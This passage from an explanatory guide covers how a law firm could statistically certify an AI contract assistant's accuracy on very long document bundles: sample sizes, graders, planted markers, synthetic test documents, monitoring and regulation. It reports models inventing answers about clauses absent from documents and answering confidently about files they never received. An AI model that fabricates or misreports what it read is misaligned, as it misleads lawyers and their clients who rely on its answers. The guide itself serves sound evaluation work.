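A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for the grouping of questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. That implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error became 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%. The firm would have to measure the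 correlation on its own documents.

The firm's claim counts whole bundles, which avoids the problem of several questions per bundle, but bundles can also resemble one another. If 149 bundles come from 60 clients and each client reuses its own templates, the firm may have little more than 60 independent results. The standard correction for groups doesn't help when there are no failures, because it estimates uncertainty from differences between results, and there are none. A cautious firm could pick one bundle at random from each client. If none of the 60 failed, the results would support an upper limit of 4.9% on the average failure rate, with every client counted equally.

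A model can give different answers to the same input. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends running each test item several times. It warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice.

But running 50 bundles six times each doesn't produce 300 independent results. If the assistant always succeeds on some bundles and always fails on others, the extra runs add no information, and the upper limit stays at 5.8%. Miller gives an example in which difficulty is spread evenly over all possible levels. Using two runs instead of one then reduces the variance of the average score by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

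*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, explains this limit by distinguishing accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they came from. More runs can make the estimate of accuracy on the fixed set as precise as desired, but the firm cares about bundles it hasn't seen yet, so it should generally spend its budget on more bundles before more runs. Repeated runs still help show whether a failure is consistent or occasional. They also help with paired comparisons, where Wang found that variation between answers usually outweighed variation between questions.

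Models whose weights are public can be tested without sampling their answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores a model's possible responses to a prompt, starting with the most probable, and calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability of an acceptable one. It then tests a random sample of prompts to get a statistical limit for the whole population of prompts. Even with exact knowledge of every response, the method would still need to sample prompts. The paper tests it on privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text, not on long documents.

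### When a program does the grading

Reading takes more time than any other part of the test. A lawyer who reads 250 words a minute needs about 20 hours for a 400,000-token bundle, or nearly 3,000 hours for 149 of them. The firm may therefore want another language model to mark the answers, but that model will make mistakes too.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a grader by two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. An assistant with a true failure rate of α will have this share of its answers flagged:

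> flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If the grader flags 90% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones, an assistant that fails at the firm's limit of 2% will have 4.74% of its answers flagged, and a perfect assistant will have 3% flagged. A grader that misses half the failures but raises no false alarms is more dangerous, because an assistant that fails 3.5% of the time will appear to fail 1.75% of the time, which is under the limit.

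The firm has to estimate both rates from answers that lawyers have marked, so Feng and colleagues lower the passing threshold to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose the firm estimated the 90% rate from 50 wrong answers and the 3% rate from 300 right ones, then ran the grader on 2,000 new answers. By their formula, the assistant passes only if the grader flags less than about 2.97% of its answers, so even a perfect assistant would fail about half the time.

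If lawyers check every flagged answer, the firm can remove the false alarms and only has to account for the failures the grader misses. If the grader catches 90% of failures, a 2% failure rate would produce confirmed failures in 1.8% of bundles, and the firm would need 165 bundles without a confirmed failure instead of 149. However, the firm needs many wrong answers to estimate the grader's catch rate, and a good assistant produces few.

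### A grid of lengths and positions

The firm could test documents of 160,000, 240,000, 320,000 and 400,000 tokens, with the key clauses at the start, middle or end, to see whether reliability drops sharply at one length or is lower when the clauses are in the middle. This makes 12 combinations, or cells.

If the firm tested each of the 12 cells with 95% confidence and certified whichever ones passed, an assistant just over the limit in every cell would have about a 46% chance of passing in at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk by 12, which raises the number of clean results needed per cell from 149 to 272. Any correction has to count every cell the firm tested. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluation statistics, applies its corrections to all the comparisons it runs so that users can't select only the favourable ones.

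The firm doesn't need a correction if it certifies the assistant only when all 12 cells pass. An assistant with a failure rate above 2% in even one cell has at most a 5% chance of passing that cell. But this rule would also reject most good assistants. With 149 bundles per cell and no failures allowed, an assistant that fails only 0.1% of the time would pass all 12 cells about 17% of the time.

When a test is meant to find drops in accuracy, correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide real ones. Zhang and colleagues made 27 comparisons and required a *p* below 0.00037 for each. With 50 problems per condition, MiMo-v2-Flash's drop from 98% at the end of a 32,000-token prompt to 74% in the middle did not meet that threshold.

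Pooling reduces the number of runs but weakens the claim. If the firm tests 25 different bundles in each of the 12 cells and all 300 results are right, the upper limit on the average failure rate across the cells is 1%, but the limit for any one cell is 11.3%. The pooled result would still be consistent with an assistant that fails on 11% of bundles in one cell and never fails in the others. If half of the firm's real bundles resembled those in the bad cell, the assistant would fail on more than 5% of all the firm's real bundles. The bundles also have to differ from cell to cell. Huang and colleagues widen their margins of error when several test items share the same base text, and a firm that reused 25 bundles in all 12 cells would have to do the same.

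### The firm's design and its cost

The main running cost is input tokens. The table assumes a price of $5 per million and an average length of 280,000 tokens, which is the average of the four lengths in the grid:

| Design | Runs | Input tokens | Cost | What a pass supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 25 bundles in each of 12 cells, no failures | 300 | 84 million | $420 | At most 1% on average over the cells, and at most 11.3% in any one cell |
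| 149 bundles in each of 12 cells, no failures | 1,788 | 501 million | $2,500 | At most 2% in every cell |
| 386 incoming bundles chosen at random, up to three failures | 386 | 108 million | $540 | At most 2% over the firm's own mix of bundles |

These costs are proportional to the price of input tokens and don't include output. If each answer, including the model's reasoning, took 10,000 tokens at $25 per million, output would add $450 to the cost of the largest design. The total would also rise if the firm's provider charges more per token for long requests. Even so, 20 hours of a lawyer's time will cost far more than one run of the model, so the number of bundles that lawyers have already reviewed will probably limit the firm more than the price of tokens.

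A sensible plan would combine the 300-run grid with the random sample of 386. The grid is for finding cells where the assistant often fails. If it fails on 11.3% of bundles in some cell, the 25 runs there have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and the firm can then investigate that cell with fresh bundles. The random sample supports the 2% claim because it reflects the lengths and positions in the firm's work. Together they take 686 runs and cost about $960 in input tokens.

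The firm should settle the prompt and settings before either test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that adjusting them on the items that produce the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If the firm rewrites its prompt after seeing two failures, it can use those bundles to improve the prompt but can't count them towards the certificate.

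The 2% would then apply to the firm's whole mix of bundles, not to the longest ones in particular. To make a separate 2% claim about bundles between 320,000 and 400,000 tokens, with the same chance of passing, the firm needs to test 386 bundles in that range. If it has received only 20 so far and the assistant got them all right, the lowest upper limit on the failure rate that it can support with those 20 is 13.9%.

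The bound still covers only the kinds of documents and lengths that the firm sampled. *Cer-Eval* assumes in its definition that the test items are independent draws from the task in question, and Kaur lists a representative sample and a large sample as separate requirements. Results from 386 English-language supply agreements of up to 400,000 tokens give no statistical limit on the failure rate for leases, agreements in German or a bundle of 600,000 tokens.

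## How can a deployer validate long-document performance?

The law firm knows how many bundles it must test to support a 2% limit. It still needs bundles with known correct answers, and it has to run them through the product its lawyers use, because that product may handle long files differently from the underlying model.

### Start with a log of real use

The firm should first record a few weeks of ordinary work. For each bundle, it should note the token count from the assistant's tokenizer, the number of files and amendments, the file formats, the share of scanned pages, and what the lawyers ask. If a third of their requests are for summaries, a failure rate for finding termination clauses won't apply to those requests.

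Suppose the log covers 120 bundles. Most have between 130,000 and 320,000 tokens, 14 are longer, and the longest has 396,000. About one page in twelve is a scan. The lawyers mostly ask the assistant to find change-of-control rights and liability caps, and to list indemnities. The tests should use those lengths, formats and questions.

### Find out what reaches the model

An assistant is a model plus software that extracts text from files, controls how much of it reaches the model and may search the rest. A law firm that tests only the model could get excellent results and still give its lawyers a product that leaves out most of each document bundle.

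This can happen in ChatGPT Enterprise, for example. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, which covers a version with a 128,000-token window, the software gives the model only the first 110,000 tokens of a long document directly. The rest goes into a search index, from which the software retrieves passages that seem relevant to the question. If the firm uploaded a 400,000-token bundle as one file, the model would directly receive just over a quarter of it.

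Several files share the same allowance. The software first divides 55,000 tokens equally among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. Here is how that would work for a bundle in four files:

| File | Tokens in the file | Tokens passed to the model | Share passed on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Master agreement | 40,000 | 17,935 | 45% |
| Amendments | 60,000 | 21,123 | 35% |
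| Schedules | 280,000 | 56,196 | 20% |
| Side letters | 20,000 | 14,746 | 74% |

More than half of the allowance goes to the schedules, which probably matter least. If a lawyer left out the schedules, the model would receive about 92% of the master agreement, 89% of the amendments and 99% of the side letters. OpenAI warns that these details may change without notice, and ChatGPT has since moved to newer models, so the firm would have to measure the current behaviour itself.

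A successful upload is no evidence that the model received the text. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives a limit of 2 million tokens per text file, far more than the earlier allowance. According to the same page, the software may leave out images embedded in files saved to a project, so a scanned schedule stored that way could be missing.

According to Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses*, its Copilot assistant sometimes uses only the beginning of a document, depending on the task. Length typically doesn't affect answers to questions about one topic, but a summary needs the whole document. A firm that tested only specific questions could therefore wrongly conclude that Copilot summarizes long documents reliably.

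The published limits can also be hard to interpret. For detailed summaries, Microsoft's *Create a summary of your document with Copilot in Word* gives a maximum of around 1.5 million words or 300 pages. At 500 words a page, 300 pages is only 150,000 words, so the firm's 300,000-word bundle is well under the word limit but twice the page limit.

Users have reported that AI assistants dropped parts of long documents without warning. In March 2026, Dennis reported in *Copilot in Word* that Copilot no longer read all of a 65,000-word document, which he noticed only from its answers. In *Long texts are not fully fed into research assistant*, a bug report to the search company Kagi, a user found that only about 2,300 of the roughly 80,000 words they uploaded reached the model. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is.

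The model may also fail to report that text is missing. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, cites tests in which OpenAI removed images from prompts but still asked about them. Its o3 model gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for the later GPT-5. The firm should test the model with an empty file and an unreadable scan, and count any answer other than a warning as a failure.

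### Plant markers throughout a bundle

To see how much text gets through, the firm can insert a short line every 10,000 tokens in a 400,000-token bundle, each with its own random code, such as "Filing note: heron 4417". It uploads the bundle exactly as a lawyer would and asks for every filing note in order, without revealing any codes. The codes that come back suggest what the software did:

| Codes in the answer | Likely explanation |
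|---|---|
| The first 11 of 40 | The software cut the text off after about 110,000 tokens |
| Codes from both ends, none from the middle | The software removed the middle |
| A few scattered codes | The software searched the bundle and passed on selected passages |
| No codes, but a good outline of the contents | The model received a summary |
| All 40 | The software could reach the whole text |

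A model can also overlook markers that it did receive, so the firm should repeat the test with the markers in new places. A cut-off will tend to appear at the same token count each time, while the positions of overlooked markers should vary.

Even a complete list doesn't prove that the model received the whole bundle at once, because the software could have searched for "filing note". When Dennis opened his document through another version of Copilot and asked for a sentence near the end, Copilot found it by searching, which didn't show that it could summarise the document. In a harder test, the markers have no words in common, and the deployer asks for every sentence that doesn't belong in a contract.

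Some markers should go in table cells, footnotes and scanned pages, because text extraction can fail there. The firm should remove all markers from the bundles it uses to measure accuracy, since a line about herons is much easier to spot than a termination clause.

### Build documents with known answers

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes a way to produce documents and correct answers together. The method, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), starts with a database of invented facts. For a collection of leases, the database holds the parties, dates and amounts, and the clauses each lease contains or lacks. Templates then turn these records into documents with varied wording and section order. People and companies keep the same relationships across documents, so a tester can ask for the total rent on all of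 one landlord's leases and calculate the answer from the database.

Nobody has to annotate the documents, and no language model has to write them or grade the answers. The tester can generate a new collection at any time, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training.

Roig regards success on generated documents as necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones. It is clearly not sufficient, since real contracts contain bad scans, contradictions and drafting that no template would produce. Calling it necessary is a little too strong, because an awkward template could confuse an assistant that reads real leases perfectly well. If the assistant fails on generated documents, the firm should look at the failures before rejecting it.

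The firm also has real bundles that lawyers have already reviewed, and it can alter copies of those in three ways.

A deployer can plant a change-of-control clause in a bundle that has no such right, using the bundle's own defined terms and numbering. Some planted clauses should refer to a transfer of voting shares instead of using the phrase "change of control".

The firm can alter a figure, for example by changing a liability cap from $5 million to $7.35 million. An assistant that answers $5 million has relied on something other than the document. The firm must change every instance of the figure, or the bundle will contain conflicting figures and the question will have no single right answer.

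The deployer can also ask questions that the bundle does not answer. RIKER includes questions about people or companies that appear nowhere and questions about details that a particular document lacks. The second kind is closer to legal work. A lawyer may well ask for the notice period in an agreement that doesn't have one, and the assistant may answer "30 days" because that is common.

The firm should keep all altered contracts well away from the client files, in case somebody mistakes one for the real agreement.

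### Score finding and inventing separately

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied RIKER to 35 open-weight models (models whose developers let anyone download and run them). The study, from March 2026, used collections of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, or levels of randomness. The fabrication rate is the share of questions about absent things to which the model gave an invented answer. These are the lowest rates that selected models reached at any setting, in percent:

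| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |

None of the 11 models Roig could test at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%. The five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not among them, so one of those might have done better.

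GLM 4.5's 1.19% is also less precise than it looks. The published rates at 32,000 tokens are nearly all multiples of one in 1,008, which would fit 126 questions run eight times each. If so, GLM 4.5 invented 12 answers, and two questions could account for all of them. Roig also picked each model's best setting after seeing the results, so a user who didn't know that setting would probably see more invented answers. The study did not cover proprietary models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, and many models have come out since.

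The results show why one accuracy score isn't enough. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 91.5% of questions about facts in a single document, and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the questions about things that weren't in the documents, while Llama invented answers to 49.5%. If nine in ten test questions had an answer in the documents, the two models' combined scores would be about 92% and 86%, which would give little sign that Llama invented answers about 15 times as often.

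A low fabrication rate can mislead too, because an assistant that always answered "not found" would have a rate of zero. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 40.0% to 32.2% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy also fell by 10 points. Fabrications and omissions also need different safeguards, because a lawyer can catch an invented clause by looking it up in the bundle, but nothing in the answer points to a clause the assistant left out.

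### Vary the length, the position and the task

For each question, the firm makes a short version containing only the agreement and the relevant amendments. It then makes longer versions, from 160,000 to 480,000 tokens in steps of 80,000, with the key clause near the start, in the middle or near the end. The correct answer is the same in every version, so the short one shows whether the assistant can answer the question at all.

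The added text should look like part of the test bundle. Schedules from another client's reviewed files are suitable, but the firm should replace their names and dates with those in the bundle. Otherwise, the assistant could identify the filler by the wrong company name and ignore it. A lawyer should then check that nothing in the added text changes the answer.

Some test tasks should require the whole bundle, such as listing every indemnity. Roig's results suggest that performance on these will deteriorate first. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document, and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that combined several documents. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend expanding the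 benchmark they built at the research institute RAND to include claims that span several documents.

To mark the assistant's lists, someone has to know how many indemnities the bundle contains. If nobody has counted them, the firm can run the assistant on the bundle twice, with and without one extra indemnity. The two lists should differ by exactly that clause. Any other difference reveals a mistake without anyone having to read the bundle. A correct difference is weaker evidence, because the assistant may have missed the same indemnities both times.

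The longest test should exceed the longest bundle the firm expects, so the lengths go up to 480,000 tokens. A test that stops too early can miss a sharp drop in accuracy like GLM 4.7's. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, that model's overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, the smallest loss of any model that got worse, and it invented fewer answers. By 200,000 tokens, it had lost another 26 points and was inventing answers to nearly half of the questions about things absent from the documents. If the assistant has a similar drop just above 400,000 tokens, the longer test could reveal it before a client sends a file slightly longer than expected.

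The tests must use the same settings as the lawyers do. In Roig's study, a temperature of zero caused few problems at 32,000 tokens. But at 200,000 tokens, 2.59% of GLM 4.7's responses ran on until the software cut them off, which counts as a failure under the firm's definition. At a temperature of 1, only 0.05% did.

### Set a length limit

The firm should choose its rule for setting the limit before it sees any results. Suppose it tests three tasks, using 25 base bundles in three positions at each length. The 1,125 runs would cost about $1,800 in input tokens at $5 per million. A length passes if the assistant fails in no more than one of 75 runs, and the limit is the longest length that passes along with every shorter one. The next length up must also have no more than seven failures, so that the limit isn't just below a length where performance collapses.

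The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and each is a count of failures out of 75:

| Length in tokens | Missed a planted clause | Invented an answer | Gave an incomplete list of indemnities |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 160,000 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 240,000 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 320,000 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 400,000 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 480,000 | 14 | 9 | 31 |

For planted clauses, the limit is 320,000 tokens because the assistant failed twice at 400,000. For inventions, the limit is also 320,000 because the assistant had nine failures at 480,000, although it passed at 400,000. It did not pass at any length on lists of indemnities.

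The difference between one failure and two could easily be chance. The firm could run fresh bundles at 400,000 tokens to find out more, but it shouldn't relax the rule just because the limit is inconvenient. The new runs also can't replace the random sample behind the 2% claim, which the firm should now draw only from bundles within the limit.

### What to do about the failures

The firm now has to deal with the 14 bundles in its log that exceed 320,000 tokens, and with the lists of indemnities. The simplest safeguard for the long bundles is software that counts a bundle's tokens before the assistant receives it, rejects any bundle over the limit and shows the lawyer the reason. This adds some reading time, but it is easy to check. It doesn't help with the indemnity lists, which were already unreliable at 160,000 tokens.

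Splitting a long bundle keeps each request within the tested range, but it can introduce new errors. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) attributes errors to three sources, which are links between the pieces, the length of the input, and the merging of results. Shorter pieces reduce only the errors caused by length. To reduce errors caused by links between the pieces, the firm can attach the definitions and the list of amendments to every piece. If the assistant summarises each piece and works from the summaries, as OpenAI suggests for very long documents, it can miss clauses that the summaries omit.

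Failures on the separate pieces also add up, so the firm should test the complete process, from upload to merged answer, and count failures by bundle.

With retrieval, a clause that the search misses never reaches the model. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one research collection, keeping the 30 best-scoring snippets for each query retained only 76% of the relevant ones, and keeping 25 retained 68%.

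In their alternative, a tester scores snippets already known to be relevant, then chooses a cut-off that would keep the desired share of them. With 99 such snippets and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the score of the 95th best. A new relevant snippet then has at least a 95% chance of being kept, provided new queries resemble those used to set the cut-off.

That guarantee covers only one snippet at a time. If a question depends on three clauses, and each is kept or dropped independently, all three are kept only about 86% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to snippets that the first search returned, and in these experiments a language model judged which snippets were relevant.

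Good evidence on whether retrieval is better than supplying the full text is hard to find. *When Context Overwhelms* (2026) compared the two, and a combination of both, using one model. No approach was best on every task. But on questions about long stories, even the best approach averaged an F1 score of only 0.05 out of 1, so the comparison does little to help the firm.

The assistant can also quote its evidence before answering, which may help it use what it has found. OpenAI suggests asking for the section number, section title and exact text behind each answer. Software can then check that every quotation appears in the bundle. This catches invented wording with almost no effort, but it can't catch an omitted clause or an accurate quotation that the assistant has misunderstood.

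Only an independent reading can reliably reveal omissions. For indemnities, the lawyers should read the bundle themselves and use the assistant's list as a second check. For change-of-control clauses within the limit, a lawyer could confirm every quotation and fully review one bundle in twenty, chosen at random. Reviewers also make mistakes, so if the assistant fails on 2% of bundles and full review catches 70% of those failures, the client still receives a wrong answer on 0.6% of fully reviewed bundles. That share could be higher if lawyers see the assistant's answer first and stop looking once they have confirmed it.

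### When to repeat the tests

A certificate applies to the product as tested. The firm should repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt, settings or upload method changes, and whenever longer bundles or new kinds of document appear in the log. Providers can also change a product without telling anyone, sometimes without realising it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes one such case. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming one-million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of the model's requests. The error made responses worse even though the requests were short and the model's name had not changed.

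Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

A customer would also have had trouble detecting the error. It affected 0.8% of requests, so a test of 149 bundles would have had about a 30% chance of missing it entirely if it affected requests independently. But the errors were clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One tester might have had a whole session of poor answers while another had none.

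Software around the model can have the same effect. At 32,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, Roig measured a fabrication rate of 6.35% for DeepSeek V3.1 on one set of machines and 14.38% on another. Roig suspects the machines ran different versions of the software that serves the model.

To watch for such changes, the firm can run 30 bundles each week that the assistant normally gets right, using the same product at different times of day. If the failure rate rises to 10%, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 runs will fail. The runs would probably miss a fault that affected only 0.8% of requests, so the firm also needs lawyers to report odd answers. After a confirmed failure, the firm should suspend the certificate until it has found the cause or repeated the full test.

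### What the rules require

The accuracy requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and their instructions to state how accurate they are. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions and arrange human oversight. Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the delay leaves the law's risk categories essentially unchanged. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and credit scoring among its examples of high-risk uses. Reviewing supply agreements for a commercial client doesn't resemble any of these, so the firm's use probably falls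 outside the high-risk rules. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them the maximum input size, but the fact that a model accepts inputs of that size isn't evidence that it is accurate on them.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, advises lawyers to check generative AI output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. It suggests that lawyers may not need to review every contract by hand if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. However, a test on short contracts would be a poor reason to skip checking long ones. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far that finding applies beyond the conditions in which they developed the system.

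### A completed statement

The firm's certificate might read as follows. Every number and date in it is invented.

> This statement covers the contract assistant with the model version, prompt, settings and upload method recorded on 2 November 2026, when used on bundles of English-language commercial supply agreements, with their amendments and schedules, of 128,000 to 320,000 tokens by the assistant's tokenizer. When a lawyer asks for every clause that lets the other party terminate on a change of control, the assistant omits or misstates at least one in no more than 2% of bundles, with 95% confidence. We drew 386 bundles at random from matters that our lawyers had already reviewed. The assistant omitted a clause in two of them, which gives an upper limit of 1.6%. The calculation treats the bundles as independent, although some clients supplied more than one, and assumes that new bundles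 resemble the reviewed ones. In separate tests with altered bundles, the assistant missed 1 of 225 planted clauses at lengths up to 320,000 tokens and invented answers to 1 of 225 questions that the bundle did not answer. At 480,000 tokens it missed 14 of 75 planted clauses. Using markers placed every 10,000 tokens, we confirmed that the software could reach the whole of each test bundle, including scanned pages. The software rejects bundles of more than 320,000 tokens, and a lawyer reviews them instead. A lawyer also checks every quoted clause against the bundle and fully reviews one bundle in twenty, chosen at random. This statement does not cover lists of indemnities, summaries, leases or documents in other languages. We run 30 test bundles every week. This statement lapses on 2 May 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt, settings or upload method changes, or if we confirm a failure in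 the weekly tests.
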